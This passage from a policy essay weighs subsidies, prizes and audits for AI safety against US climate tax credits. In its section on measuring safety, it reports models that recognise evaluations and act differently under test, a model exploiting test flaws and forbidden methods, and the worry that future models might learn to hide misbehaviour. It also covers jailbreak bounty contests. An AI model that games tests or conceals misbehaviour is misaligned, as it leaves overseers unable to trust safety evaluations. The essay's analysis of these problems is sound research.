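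Suppose developing such a device costs $200 million and buyers want 10,000 of them. Each costs $20,000 to make, and buyers will pay no more than $25,000 once it exists. The supplier would recover only $50 million of its development costs, so it won't start. If the government promises a top-up of $20,000 on each of the first 8,000 devices, the supplier earns another $160 million and makes a $10 million profit. If nobody builds the device, the government pays nothing.

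If a supplier has already done most of the work and needs only $40 million to finish, it would go ahead without help, and the $160 million would be a windfall. Critics make this complaint about the pneumococcal promise. The government could easily repeat the mistake, because suppliers have a strong incentive to make their products sound further from completion than they are. An auction in which suppliers compete to accept the smallest top-up would help, provided that more than one could make the device.

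Evaluation software is harder to buy this way. Vaccine makers needed factories to serve more children, but another copy of a program costs almost nothing, so paying for each copy makes little sense. A single prize followed by free release would spread the software faster. The organiser could plant hidden flaws in a set of models and reward the program that found the most, but the result would depend heavily on which flaws were chosen. A program that relied on talking to models would have found little difference between the two charter-trained models in Baines and colleagues' experiment, although those models made very different choices. It is also unclear whether any test can measure safety well enough to justify payment, which is a larger problem for both prizes and purchase commitments.

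Interpretability tools are the hardest to specify. A buyer could ask for a tool that recovers a fact testers have hidden in a model, but a tool might do this well and still give a wrong account of reasoning that no one planted. Until researchers can say what counts as a correct explanation of a model, a government that wants more interpretability research will have to choose promising teams and accept that some will fail.

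## Whether safety results can be measured well enough to pay for

A government that could measure safety directly could pay developers for making a model safer, regardless of what they spent. Developers would then earn nothing by relabelling product work as safety research. But they would have a new reason to look for ways to score well without making their models safer, so the measure would have to be hard to game.

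### Paying for certified safety

In theory, paying for results works better than paying for effort. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, Jensen's summary of work with Trager and Emery-Xu, uses their race model to compare three policies. A government can subsidise safety research alone, subsidise all of a developer's spending if a third-party audit finds that its plans meet a safety threshold, or use the same audit to penalise developers that fall short. All three promote safety better than a general discount on compute, but the two policies that use audits can achieve much more than the subsidy for safety research, and at a lower cost.

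Developers might even welcome a large enough penalty, because they would no longer have to fear losing to a rival that cuts corners.

The threshold has to apply to how safe a developer will be after it receives the subsidy. A certified developer gets a discount on all its spending, so it invests more in performance as well as in safety. In the race model with *α* = *β* = 0.5 and *θ* = 1.5, suppose a developer divides its compute equally between safety and performance and has odds of 3 to 1 of avoiding a disaster. If the subsidy lets it double the compute it uses for each, its odds fall to about 2.5 to 1. A government that checked safety only before granting the subsidy would have paid the developer to become less safe. To keep its odds at 3 to 1, the developer would have to put about 57 percent of the doubled compute into safety.

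In the theoretical model, an auditor can calculate safety from a spending plan because an equation connects the two, but nobody knows the real equation. An audit of real plans would mostly establish what a developer intends to spend, and the developer could relabel that spending. A useful certificate would have to depend on tests of the AI model.

### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

Researchers usually test models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general capability. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put every test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on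 which the models differ most. Model *i*'s capability score is

*Cᵢ* = *w*₁*B*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*B*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*B*ᵢ₁₂

where *B*ᵢ₁ is its standardised result on the first test and *w*₁ is that test's weight. This single score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the models' results.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order and −100 percent means the reverse. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability that strongly is hardly distinct from a capability test. The researchers called correlations below 40 percent low.

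| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
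| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks rose closely with capability. The name of a benchmark's research field did not reliably predict whether its scores would. Scores on older robustness tests, which use deliberately tricky questions, rose with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks fell slightly.

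Two ways of scoring the same property can give different answers. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 90 percent sure and is right 90 percent of the time, and another is always 60 percent sure and is right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.24. A prize for a low Brier score would therefore reward accuracy as well as calibration. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with language models' accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration error alone.

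A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capabilities, since people benefit when models repeat fewer misconceptions, whatever the cause. The problem for a subsidy is additionality, because a developer that trains a larger model for commercial reasons will improve its TruthfulQA score anyway. A payment tied to that score would reward scaling, and might help to pay for more of it. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

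### What newer studies have found

The models tested in *Safetywashing* are now obsolete, and its exact correlations may be too. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on four newer benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Its headline score combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction *π* of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores

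2*π*/(1 + *π*)

In R-Judge, *π* is 0.527, so the score is 0.690. This is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which can at least partly tell the records apart. Models' capability correlated strongly with their scores but weakly with the share of safe records they recognised as safe.

Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues could compare across three benchmarks, the small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, although it recognised only 4 percent of R-Judge's safe records as safe. A payment based on AgentHarm could reward a developer for an incompetent model.

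Wang and colleagues also found that correlations from a few models can be badly misleading. Among seven models, those that did better on one part of R-Judge appeared to be less safe on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 when 18 models were included. A government that judges five or six frontier developers by comparing them with each other could be misled in the same way.

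The study's most encouraging result is that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on which company had made them. Developers' choices may therefore affect safety, and a good measure could be used to reward safer choices. But the study included only a few models from most companies, and it can't show what caused the differences.

Broader surveys find that benchmarks leave out much of what a government would want to buy. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81 percent tested only for known risks and 79 percent mainly reported pass or fail rates, which count a trivial failure the same as a disastrous one. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that 24 of 40 agent benchmarks measured only safety, so an agent that refused to do anything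 could score well.

Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how often people make that request. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1 percent of requests for hateful content and 84.8 percent of requests for sexual content, but users asked for sexual content about 42 times as often. On those figures, the model would produce hateful content about seven times in every 100,000 queries and sexual content about 900 times. (The paper's table gives about 120 for sexual content, which doesn't match its own inputs.) A payment per point of refusal rate would value a one-point improvement equally in either category. Even the adjusted figures don't account for how much harm each answer does.

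### Paying only for what capability doesn't explain

A government could try to subtract the effect of scaling. Suppose that, across existing models, the average safety score is

40 + 5 × capability score

and the government pays $2 million per point of improvement. Two developers each start with a capability score of 2 and a safety score of 50, exactly as the formula predicts. Developer A trains a much larger model, while developer B improves the safety of its existing one.

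| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| New capability score | 5 | 2 |
| New safety score | 68 | 58 |
| Improvement that capability predicts | 15 points | 0 points |
| Payment for the whole improvement | $36 million | $16 million |
| Payment for improvement beyond the prediction | $6 million | $16 million |

The adjustment makes B's safety work pay better than A's scaling, but the payments depend heavily on the formula. A should receive $12 million if each point of capability really adds only 4 points of safety, and nothing if it adds 6 or more. A new frontier model is also more capable than the models used to estimate the formula, so its predicted score is a guess.

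Developers could also cheat on the capability tests. If A deliberately scored 4 instead of 5, the predicted improvement would fall by 5 points and A's payment would rise by $10 million. An honest developer could be overpaid too, because the formula counts as safety any ability the capability tests miss. Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability using only two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and acknowledge that these don't measure planning or tool use.

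The formula may also underpay companies for safety work. If the companies with the most capable models also do the most safety training, the formula will attribute some of that training's benefit to capability. And if the government updates the formula as developers adopt each other's methods, a developer that shares a good method will raise the standard for its own next model. Sweden's refunded pollution charge discourages sharing in much the same way. The government could avoid this by keeping the formula unchanged for several years, but the formula would then become less accurate as models changed.

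### Models that recognise or cheat on tests

A score is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often detect evaluations, which makes safety results less trustworthy if the models then behave differently.

How much this changes behaviour is uncertain. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 percent of other episodes. But it found no systematic effect of such reasoning on outcomes. In one episode the model reasoned that refusing a dangerous instruction might be the correct answer to a test, then carried out the instruction anyway.

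Experiments that change a model's reasoning are better evidence of cause and effect, but their results conflict. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models misbehaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less often when researchers added such reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a later study of open-weight models in which similar changes had little effect on the models' answers. A subsidy could make the problem worse, because if a developer keeps whichever version of a model scores best on a test that determines its subsidy, it may select the version that is best at recognising the test.

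A model can also cheat on tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often exploited flaws in the tests or used forbidden methods, and it had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in the same way.

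| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The time horizon measures capability, which a government would need to measure to subtract the effect of scaling. Here, the result changed more than twentyfold depending on how cheating was treated.

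METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was so visible, because OpenAI would probably have noticed worse behaviour too. It would worry more if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. A government that paid for lower rates of detected misbehaviour could therefore be paying for better hiding rather than safer models. METR says a test before release can't distinguish the two without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

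### Bounties for safety flaws

Developers already pay outsiders for one kind of safety result, proof that a safeguard doesn't work. The outsiders usually look for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. Claims to have found one are fairly easy to check because the developer can repeat the attack.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two contests to break filters that block dangerous questions and answers. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In a public test of an improved version, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours. The filters held for five days, but four participants then passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic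 paid the four a total of $55,000, or about $15 per hour of all participants' time.

An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of safety. If testers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they have about a 44 percent chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. The two contests used different filters and questions, so the first system may have been stronger, but the lack of a winner doesn't establish that. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a later system that increased computing needs by only about 1 percent, compared with 23.7 percent for its predecessor. Testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours, which is promising, but they spent less than half as many hours as the public test.

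Rewards have since risen. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled its reward for defeating a set of biosafety questions to $50,000. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI also pays up to $7,500 through a public programme for other safety problems. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026), this programme covers attacks that hijack an AI agent at least half the time, but not jailbreaks. It complements an older bounty for conventional security flaws, which Infosecurity Magazine says has rewarded 409 discoveries since April 2023.

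The two biological programmes accept only selected applicants and require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic decides at its own discretion whether a jailbreak deserves a reward, and participants need its permission to publish a jailbreak, even after it has been fixed. Keeping a working attack secret is sensible, but permanent secrecy stops other developers from learning from it. A government could add public money to these rewards on condition that an independent panel judges disputed claims and that developers share fixed flaws with each other in confidence.

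Bounties work less well for dangers that an outsider can't demonstrate. A participant can show that a filter fails, but would struggle to prove that a model is hiding its aims. A government could reasonably pay for a filter's resistance to attack, tested by independent experts for a fixed number of hours, but it couldn't yet pay for a model's overall safety in the same way.

### Who should check the results

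The developer knows its model best but would be judging its own claim to public money. An outside evaluator needs the developer's cooperation. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and to a version without some safeguards. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before it was published.

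METR says both sides understood that this review was only to protect confidential information, and that it didn't change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, and its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carries the same warning. Such an arrangement may be good enough for research but not for deciding who receives a subsidy.

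Arbel proposes a safety leaderboard run by an "attestation body." If the same body also certified which developers qualified for payment, its funding would matter as much as its expertise. Suppose a certificate is worth $50 million to a developer, and an evaluator charges $1 million to decide whether to grant it. If the developer chooses the evaluator, the evaluator risks losing future business by refusing the certificate.

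A public body could instead charge every developer a fee, assign evaluators itself and pay them the same amount whatever they find. It could have another team repeat some evaluations, and keep part of each test secret so that developers can't train for it. A government laboratory such as UK AISI could do some of the work, but its alignment fund relies on money from developers, so any decision to pay developers would need to be kept separate from the fund. Whoever does the testing needs the right to publish its conclusions without the developer's approval, after removing details that would help attackers.

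### Taking the money back after a failure

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose recapture for tax benefits. Recapture could also correct some mistaken safety certificates once a system fails, and the threat of repayment would discourage a developer from seeking a certificate when it knew about a weakness the tests had missed.

Requiring developers to repay a subsidy if their safeguard fails works best for failures that are fairly common and easy to see. Suppose a developer receives $50 million for a safeguard and must repay it all if the safeguard fails within five years. If a poor safeguard has a 40 percent chance of failing and a good one has a 10 percent chance, the expected repayment is $20 million for the poor one and $5 million for the good one. The $15 million difference gives the developer a substantial reason to choose the better safeguard.

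The incentive almost disappears for a rare catastrophe. Reducing the catastrophe's probability from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would lower the expected repayment by only $250,000. A developer might also be bankrupt after a catastrophe, or its lawyers might spend years disputing the cause.

The government could make repayment depend on a proven weakness instead of actual harm. It could hold the $50 million in a separate account and release $10 million a year, stopping if anyone won a bounty by defeating the safeguard. The money remaining in the account would still be available if the developer went bankrupt, and the government wouldn't have to wait for a disaster. But the developer would lose money whenever an outsider found a flaw, so an independent panel would have to judge the bounty claims. Developers should also lose less if they report and repair a weakness themselves, or they would have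 a financial incentive to conceal it.

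## American climate policy and the political preference for subsidies

AI risk is hard to measure, which is one reason to subsidise safeguards instead of taxing the risk. But governments often choose subsidies even when they can measure the harm. A power company can calculate its carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, and economists have long advised governments to put a price on emissions. The United States has mostly paid companies and households to use cleaner energy instead.

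### From a carbon price to tax credits

In June 2009 the House of Representatives voted 219–212 for a bill to cap most of the country's greenhouse-gas emissions. Companies would have needed tradable permits to emit, which would have put a price on emissions. The bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and in July 2010 the Senate's leaders gave up without holding a vote.

The next major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, had no general carbon price. It offered tax credits for clean electricity, electric vehicles, carbon capture and factories making clean-energy equipment. *Emissions and Energy Impacts of the Inflation Reduction Act* compared several models of the law's effects. According to Scientific American, the models projected that emissions in 2035 would be 43 to 48 percent below the 2005 level with the law, and 27 to 35 percent below without it.

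Congress's official forecasters first estimated that the credits would cost $271 billion over ten years. Most of the credits had no overall limit, so the cost depended on how many people claimed them. *Economic Implications of the Climate Provisions of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram, 2023) estimated a cost of $780 billion to $1,070 billion, or about $240 billion if high interest rates and equipment costs held back construction. By 2024 the official estimate had risen above $700 billion, according to *Climate Policy Reform Options in 2025* (Bistline, Clausing and colleagues, 2024).

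### The same cut for less money

The 2023 paper also compares the credits with a carbon price that would lead to the same emissions from power stations each year. The table shows the results for 2035.

| | With the credits | With a carbon price |
|---|---|---|
| Power-sector emissions below 2005 | 68% | 68% |
| Electricity from coal without carbon capture | 8% | 4% |
| Electricity from gas | 18% | 34% |
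| Electricity from wind and solar | 41% | 32% |
| Price of generating a megawatt-hour | $52 | $62 |
| Average cost per ton of emissions prevented | $45–61 | $10 |

The carbon price costs less because it encourages companies to switch from coal to gas, a cheap way to reduce emissions. A credit doesn't distinguish between coal and gas. Suppose a new wind farm earns $27.50 in credits per megawatt-hour. If it replaces a coal plant that emits a ton per megawatt-hour, the government pays $27.50 per ton prevented. If it replaces a gas plant that emits 0.4 tons, the government pays almost $69 per ton. If it replaces a hydroelectric dam, the government pays the same credit and emissions don't fall.

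The carbon price in this comparison is idealised, and a real law would probably include costly exemptions. The credits were also worthwhile on these estimates, because Bistline and colleagues cite central estimates of $120 to $400 for the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. But the government could have cut emissions by the same amount with a carbon price, at a much lower cost to the economy.

Credits have two other disadvantages. They need revenue from other taxes, which the Tax Foundation argues reduce growth, whereas a carbon price raises revenue. They also make electricity cheaper, so people have less reason to save it. In the 2023 paper's theoretical model, the best policy is a carbon tax with no clean-energy subsidy, unless the whole industry learns to make clean equipment more cheaply as companies build more of it. In that case, companies build too little, and the best policy is to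 subsidise clean energy as well as tax carbon.

The 2024 paper examines such combinations. Its carbon fee starts at $15 a ton in 2027, rises to $65 by 2035 and exempts petrol sold to drivers.

| Policy | Emissions below 2005 in 2035 | Cost of credits, 2026–35 | Revenue from the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing credits | 49% | $1,570 billion | None |
| Electricity credits raised by half | 51% | $2,100 billion | None |
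| Existing credits plus the fee | 62% | $2,010 billion | $590 billion |
| Electricity credits only, plus the fee | 57% | $840 billion | $660 billion |

Raising the electricity credits by half costs another $530 billion and reduces emissions by only two more percentage points. Adding the fee to the existing credits reduces emissions by 13 points and saves the government about $150 billion.

### Why subsidies are easier to pass

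A $1 billion subsidy shared among ten companies is worth $100 million to each, but costs the average American household only about $8. The companies have a strong reason to lobby for it, while hardly any household has a reason to lobby against it. The companies would have an equally strong reason to lobby against a $1 billion tax on them, and hardly any household would have a reason to lobby for it. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

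James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1975 that industries prefer emission limits to taxes. A limit can restrict production as a cartel would, which raises prices and may increase existing companies' profits. A tax makes companies pay for every ton they still emit. Buchanan and Tullock compared taxes with limits, but companies usually prefer a subsidy to either.

Suppose a plant emits 100 tons. Preventing the first ton costs almost nothing, and the cost rises steadily to $20 for the twentieth. Each policy in the table leads the plant to prevent 20 tons.

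| Policy | Cost of preventing 20 tons | Payment | Net result for the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of $20 per ton emitted | $200 | Pays $1,600 | −$1,800 |
| Limit of 80 tons | $200 | None | −$200 |
| Subsidy of $20 per ton prevented | $200 | Receives $400 | +$200 |

The 2022 law's main credit for clean electricity was five times as large for projects that paid prevailing wages and trained apprentices, and projects could earn bonuses for using American steel and building in designated energy communities. These conditions can win support from unions and steelmakers, but they may also raise the cost of preventing each ton of emissions.

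Voters seem to prefer subsidies as well. Bistline and colleagues' 2023 paper cites two 2020 studies which found that subsidies tend to poll better than carbon prices in America, and suggests this may be partly because tax credits hide the cost. It also cites a 2019 poll in which 43 percent of adults were unwilling to pay even $1 more on their monthly utility bill. Credits costing $780 billion over ten years come to about $50 a month per household, but households don't receive a bill for them. The poll is only indirect evidence for this explanation, because its question was about a higher bill and did not offer a subsidy as the alternative.

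The Senate's rules explain less of the preference for subsidies. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 through budget reconciliation, a procedure that works as well for a carbon tax as for a tax credit.

### Do subsidies lead to stricter rules?

Some political scientists see subsidies as the first step towards a carbon price. Jonas Meckling and three colleagues argued in *Science* in 2015 that support for clean industries creates companies and workers who benefit from strict climate policy and will lobby for it. Subsidies can also make clean technology cheaper, so that a later carbon tax is less of a burden. The opposing view is that recipients will lobby to keep their subsidies, and that politicians who can point to a popular spending programme will face less pressure to do anything harder.

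American experience gives the first view little support at the federal level. Congress had offered tax credits for renewable electricity since 1992, but 30 years later the country had no federal carbon price. State carbon-pricing schemes covered about 6 percent of the country's greenhouse-gas emissions, while carbon prices covered 55 percent of emissions in the rest of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

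In July 2025, less than three years after the credits became law, a Republican Congress cut them. The Roosevelt Institute's *Where America's Clean Energy, Manufacturing, and Emissions Trajectories Stand* (2026) says that electric-car buyers lost their credits, and that wind and solar projects would lose theirs unless they began construction by July 2026 or entered service by the end of 2027. But some Republicans defended other credits, and Congress kept support for nuclear power, geothermal power and battery manufacturing. The subsidies had therefore created a coalition, but its members were protecting their own credits rather than demanding a carbon price.

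In the Center on Global Energy Policy's *After the OBBBA, Most of the Power Sector’s Clean Transition Still Stands*, Lily Bermel, a visiting fellow at Columbia University, estimates that 74 percent of the new clean generating capacity expected by 2035 under the earlier policies will still be built, and that 67 percent of the expected cut in power-sector emissions will still happen.

These percentages overstate how much of the credits' effect survived, because they include projects that companies would have built without any credits. Suppose companies would have built 100 gigawatts with the original credits, 74 after the cuts and 60 with no credits. The original credits would then have added 40 gigawatts, of which only 14, or 35 percent, would remain after the cuts.

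Bermel also relied on Energy Innovation's model, which projects the smallest change of the three models the Roosevelt Institute compares. The table shows how far below the 2005 level emissions would be in 2035 under each model.

| Model | Before the 2025 changes | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton University | 40–44% | 25% |
| Rhodium Group | 41% | 32% |
| Energy Innovation | 45% | 41% |

Companies also reacted, cancelling $57 billion of clean-energy investment in 2025. That equalled 41 percent of the investment they announced that year, up from 5 percent in 2023. The economist Noah Kaufman told Heatmap (*New Report Says Trump Hasn’t Squashed Biden’s Clean Energy Buildout*) that the 2022 law mattered most because it gave America a climate strategy to show the world, and that "basically none" of this is left.

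The Trump administration also withdrew federal limits on power-plant emissions, which Bermel says would have produced the deepest cuts, so the 2025 changes don't show that subsidies are less durable than regulation. Subsidies can still end before any stricter policy follows, as happened in 2025, but power stations built with their help will keep running.

### Arbel's case for starting with incentives

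Arbel makes a similar sequencing argument for AI. He says rewards suit a deregulatory government, "foreclose nothing" and prepare the way for later rules. One of his examples is Volvo, which began fitting three-point belts to all its cars in 1959, nine years before American law required carmakers to install seat belts. Another is the safety institute that the American nuclear industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

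Neither example involved a subsidy, and the nuclear industry acted after an accident and already had a federal regulator. The examples are good evidence that voluntary practice can come before a legal requirement, but not that a tax credit would help create one. The climate credits suggest that developers receiving a safety credit would defend it and might still oppose a tax or a mandate.

Politics have also changed since Arbel wrote in April 2026. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two presidential directives from June as a more cautious approach. One of them asks developers to give the government access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days. PPC Land (2026) reports that Trump delayed signing after industry objections, and the final order cut the period to 30 days. AI companies evidently have a lot of influence over rules that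 would slow them down, as Olson would have predicted.

### What Congress and the companies have proposed

The largest tax benefit under discussion would make AI cheaper to build. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the government to extend a 25 percent credit for chip factories to AI servers, data centres and electrical grid equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks U.S. to expand CHIPS Act tax credit*. The extension would probably require a new law. A developer that built a $10 billion data centre would receive $2.5 billion, as much as ARI's credit would pay on $10 billion of safety research. The developer could use the data centre for anything, so the credit would be a general compute subsidy, which can make a race more dangerous in Jensen and colleagues' model.

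Another proposal, the AI Workforce Training Act, would give employers a tax credit for 30 percent of the cost of teaching staff to use, manage and build AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year, according to FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach*. The credit would cover courses in AI ethics, but also lessons in writing prompts.

The closest thing to a federal safety subsidy is in the draft Great American AI Act, which a House Democrat and a House Republican published in June 2026. It would authorise $100 million a year for three years for the government's AI standards centre, which evaluates models and writes voluntary guidelines. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* says the bill would also fund security improvements to widely used open-source software and require large frontier developers to report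 serious safety incidents. None of these proposals appears to include a tax credit like ARI's for safety research.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, offers no subsidy and imposes no charge. Each company agrees to four things:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent them from hacking other systems
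- have an internal team check that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too
- give an independent committee of its board responsibility for overseeing the controls and making sure that problems are fixed

The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint the auditors and that the accord sets no common testing method. Basu (2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race.

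The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law. This is another kind of sequencing, in which voluntary practice comes before legal requirements, but it also lets the companies write the first draft of their own regulation.

There appears to be no published poll on whether Americans would rather subsidise AI safety, tax AI risk or require safeguards by law. In Heatmap's polling, 71 percent would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. People may object to data centres because of noise, electricity prices or water use, so this is weak evidence of how they would want the government to make AI safer. It does suggest that a tax on AI companies might be more popular than a tax on household energy.

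### Could a charge on AI pay for a safety credit?

A charge on AI companies could pay for a subsidy, as with the carbon fee. A 25 percent credit on $4 billion of safety research would cost $1 billion a year, which a 1 percent charge on $100 billion of AI chips would cover. The government would not need to raise other taxes, and computing power would become slightly more expensive instead of cheaper.

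A charge on chips would be much cruder than a carbon price. Every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, whereas a developer can use the same chip to train a dangerous model or to test its safeguards. The government could refund the charge on chips used for safety research, but inspectors would then have to decide which computing counted as safety work, as they would with a tax credit.
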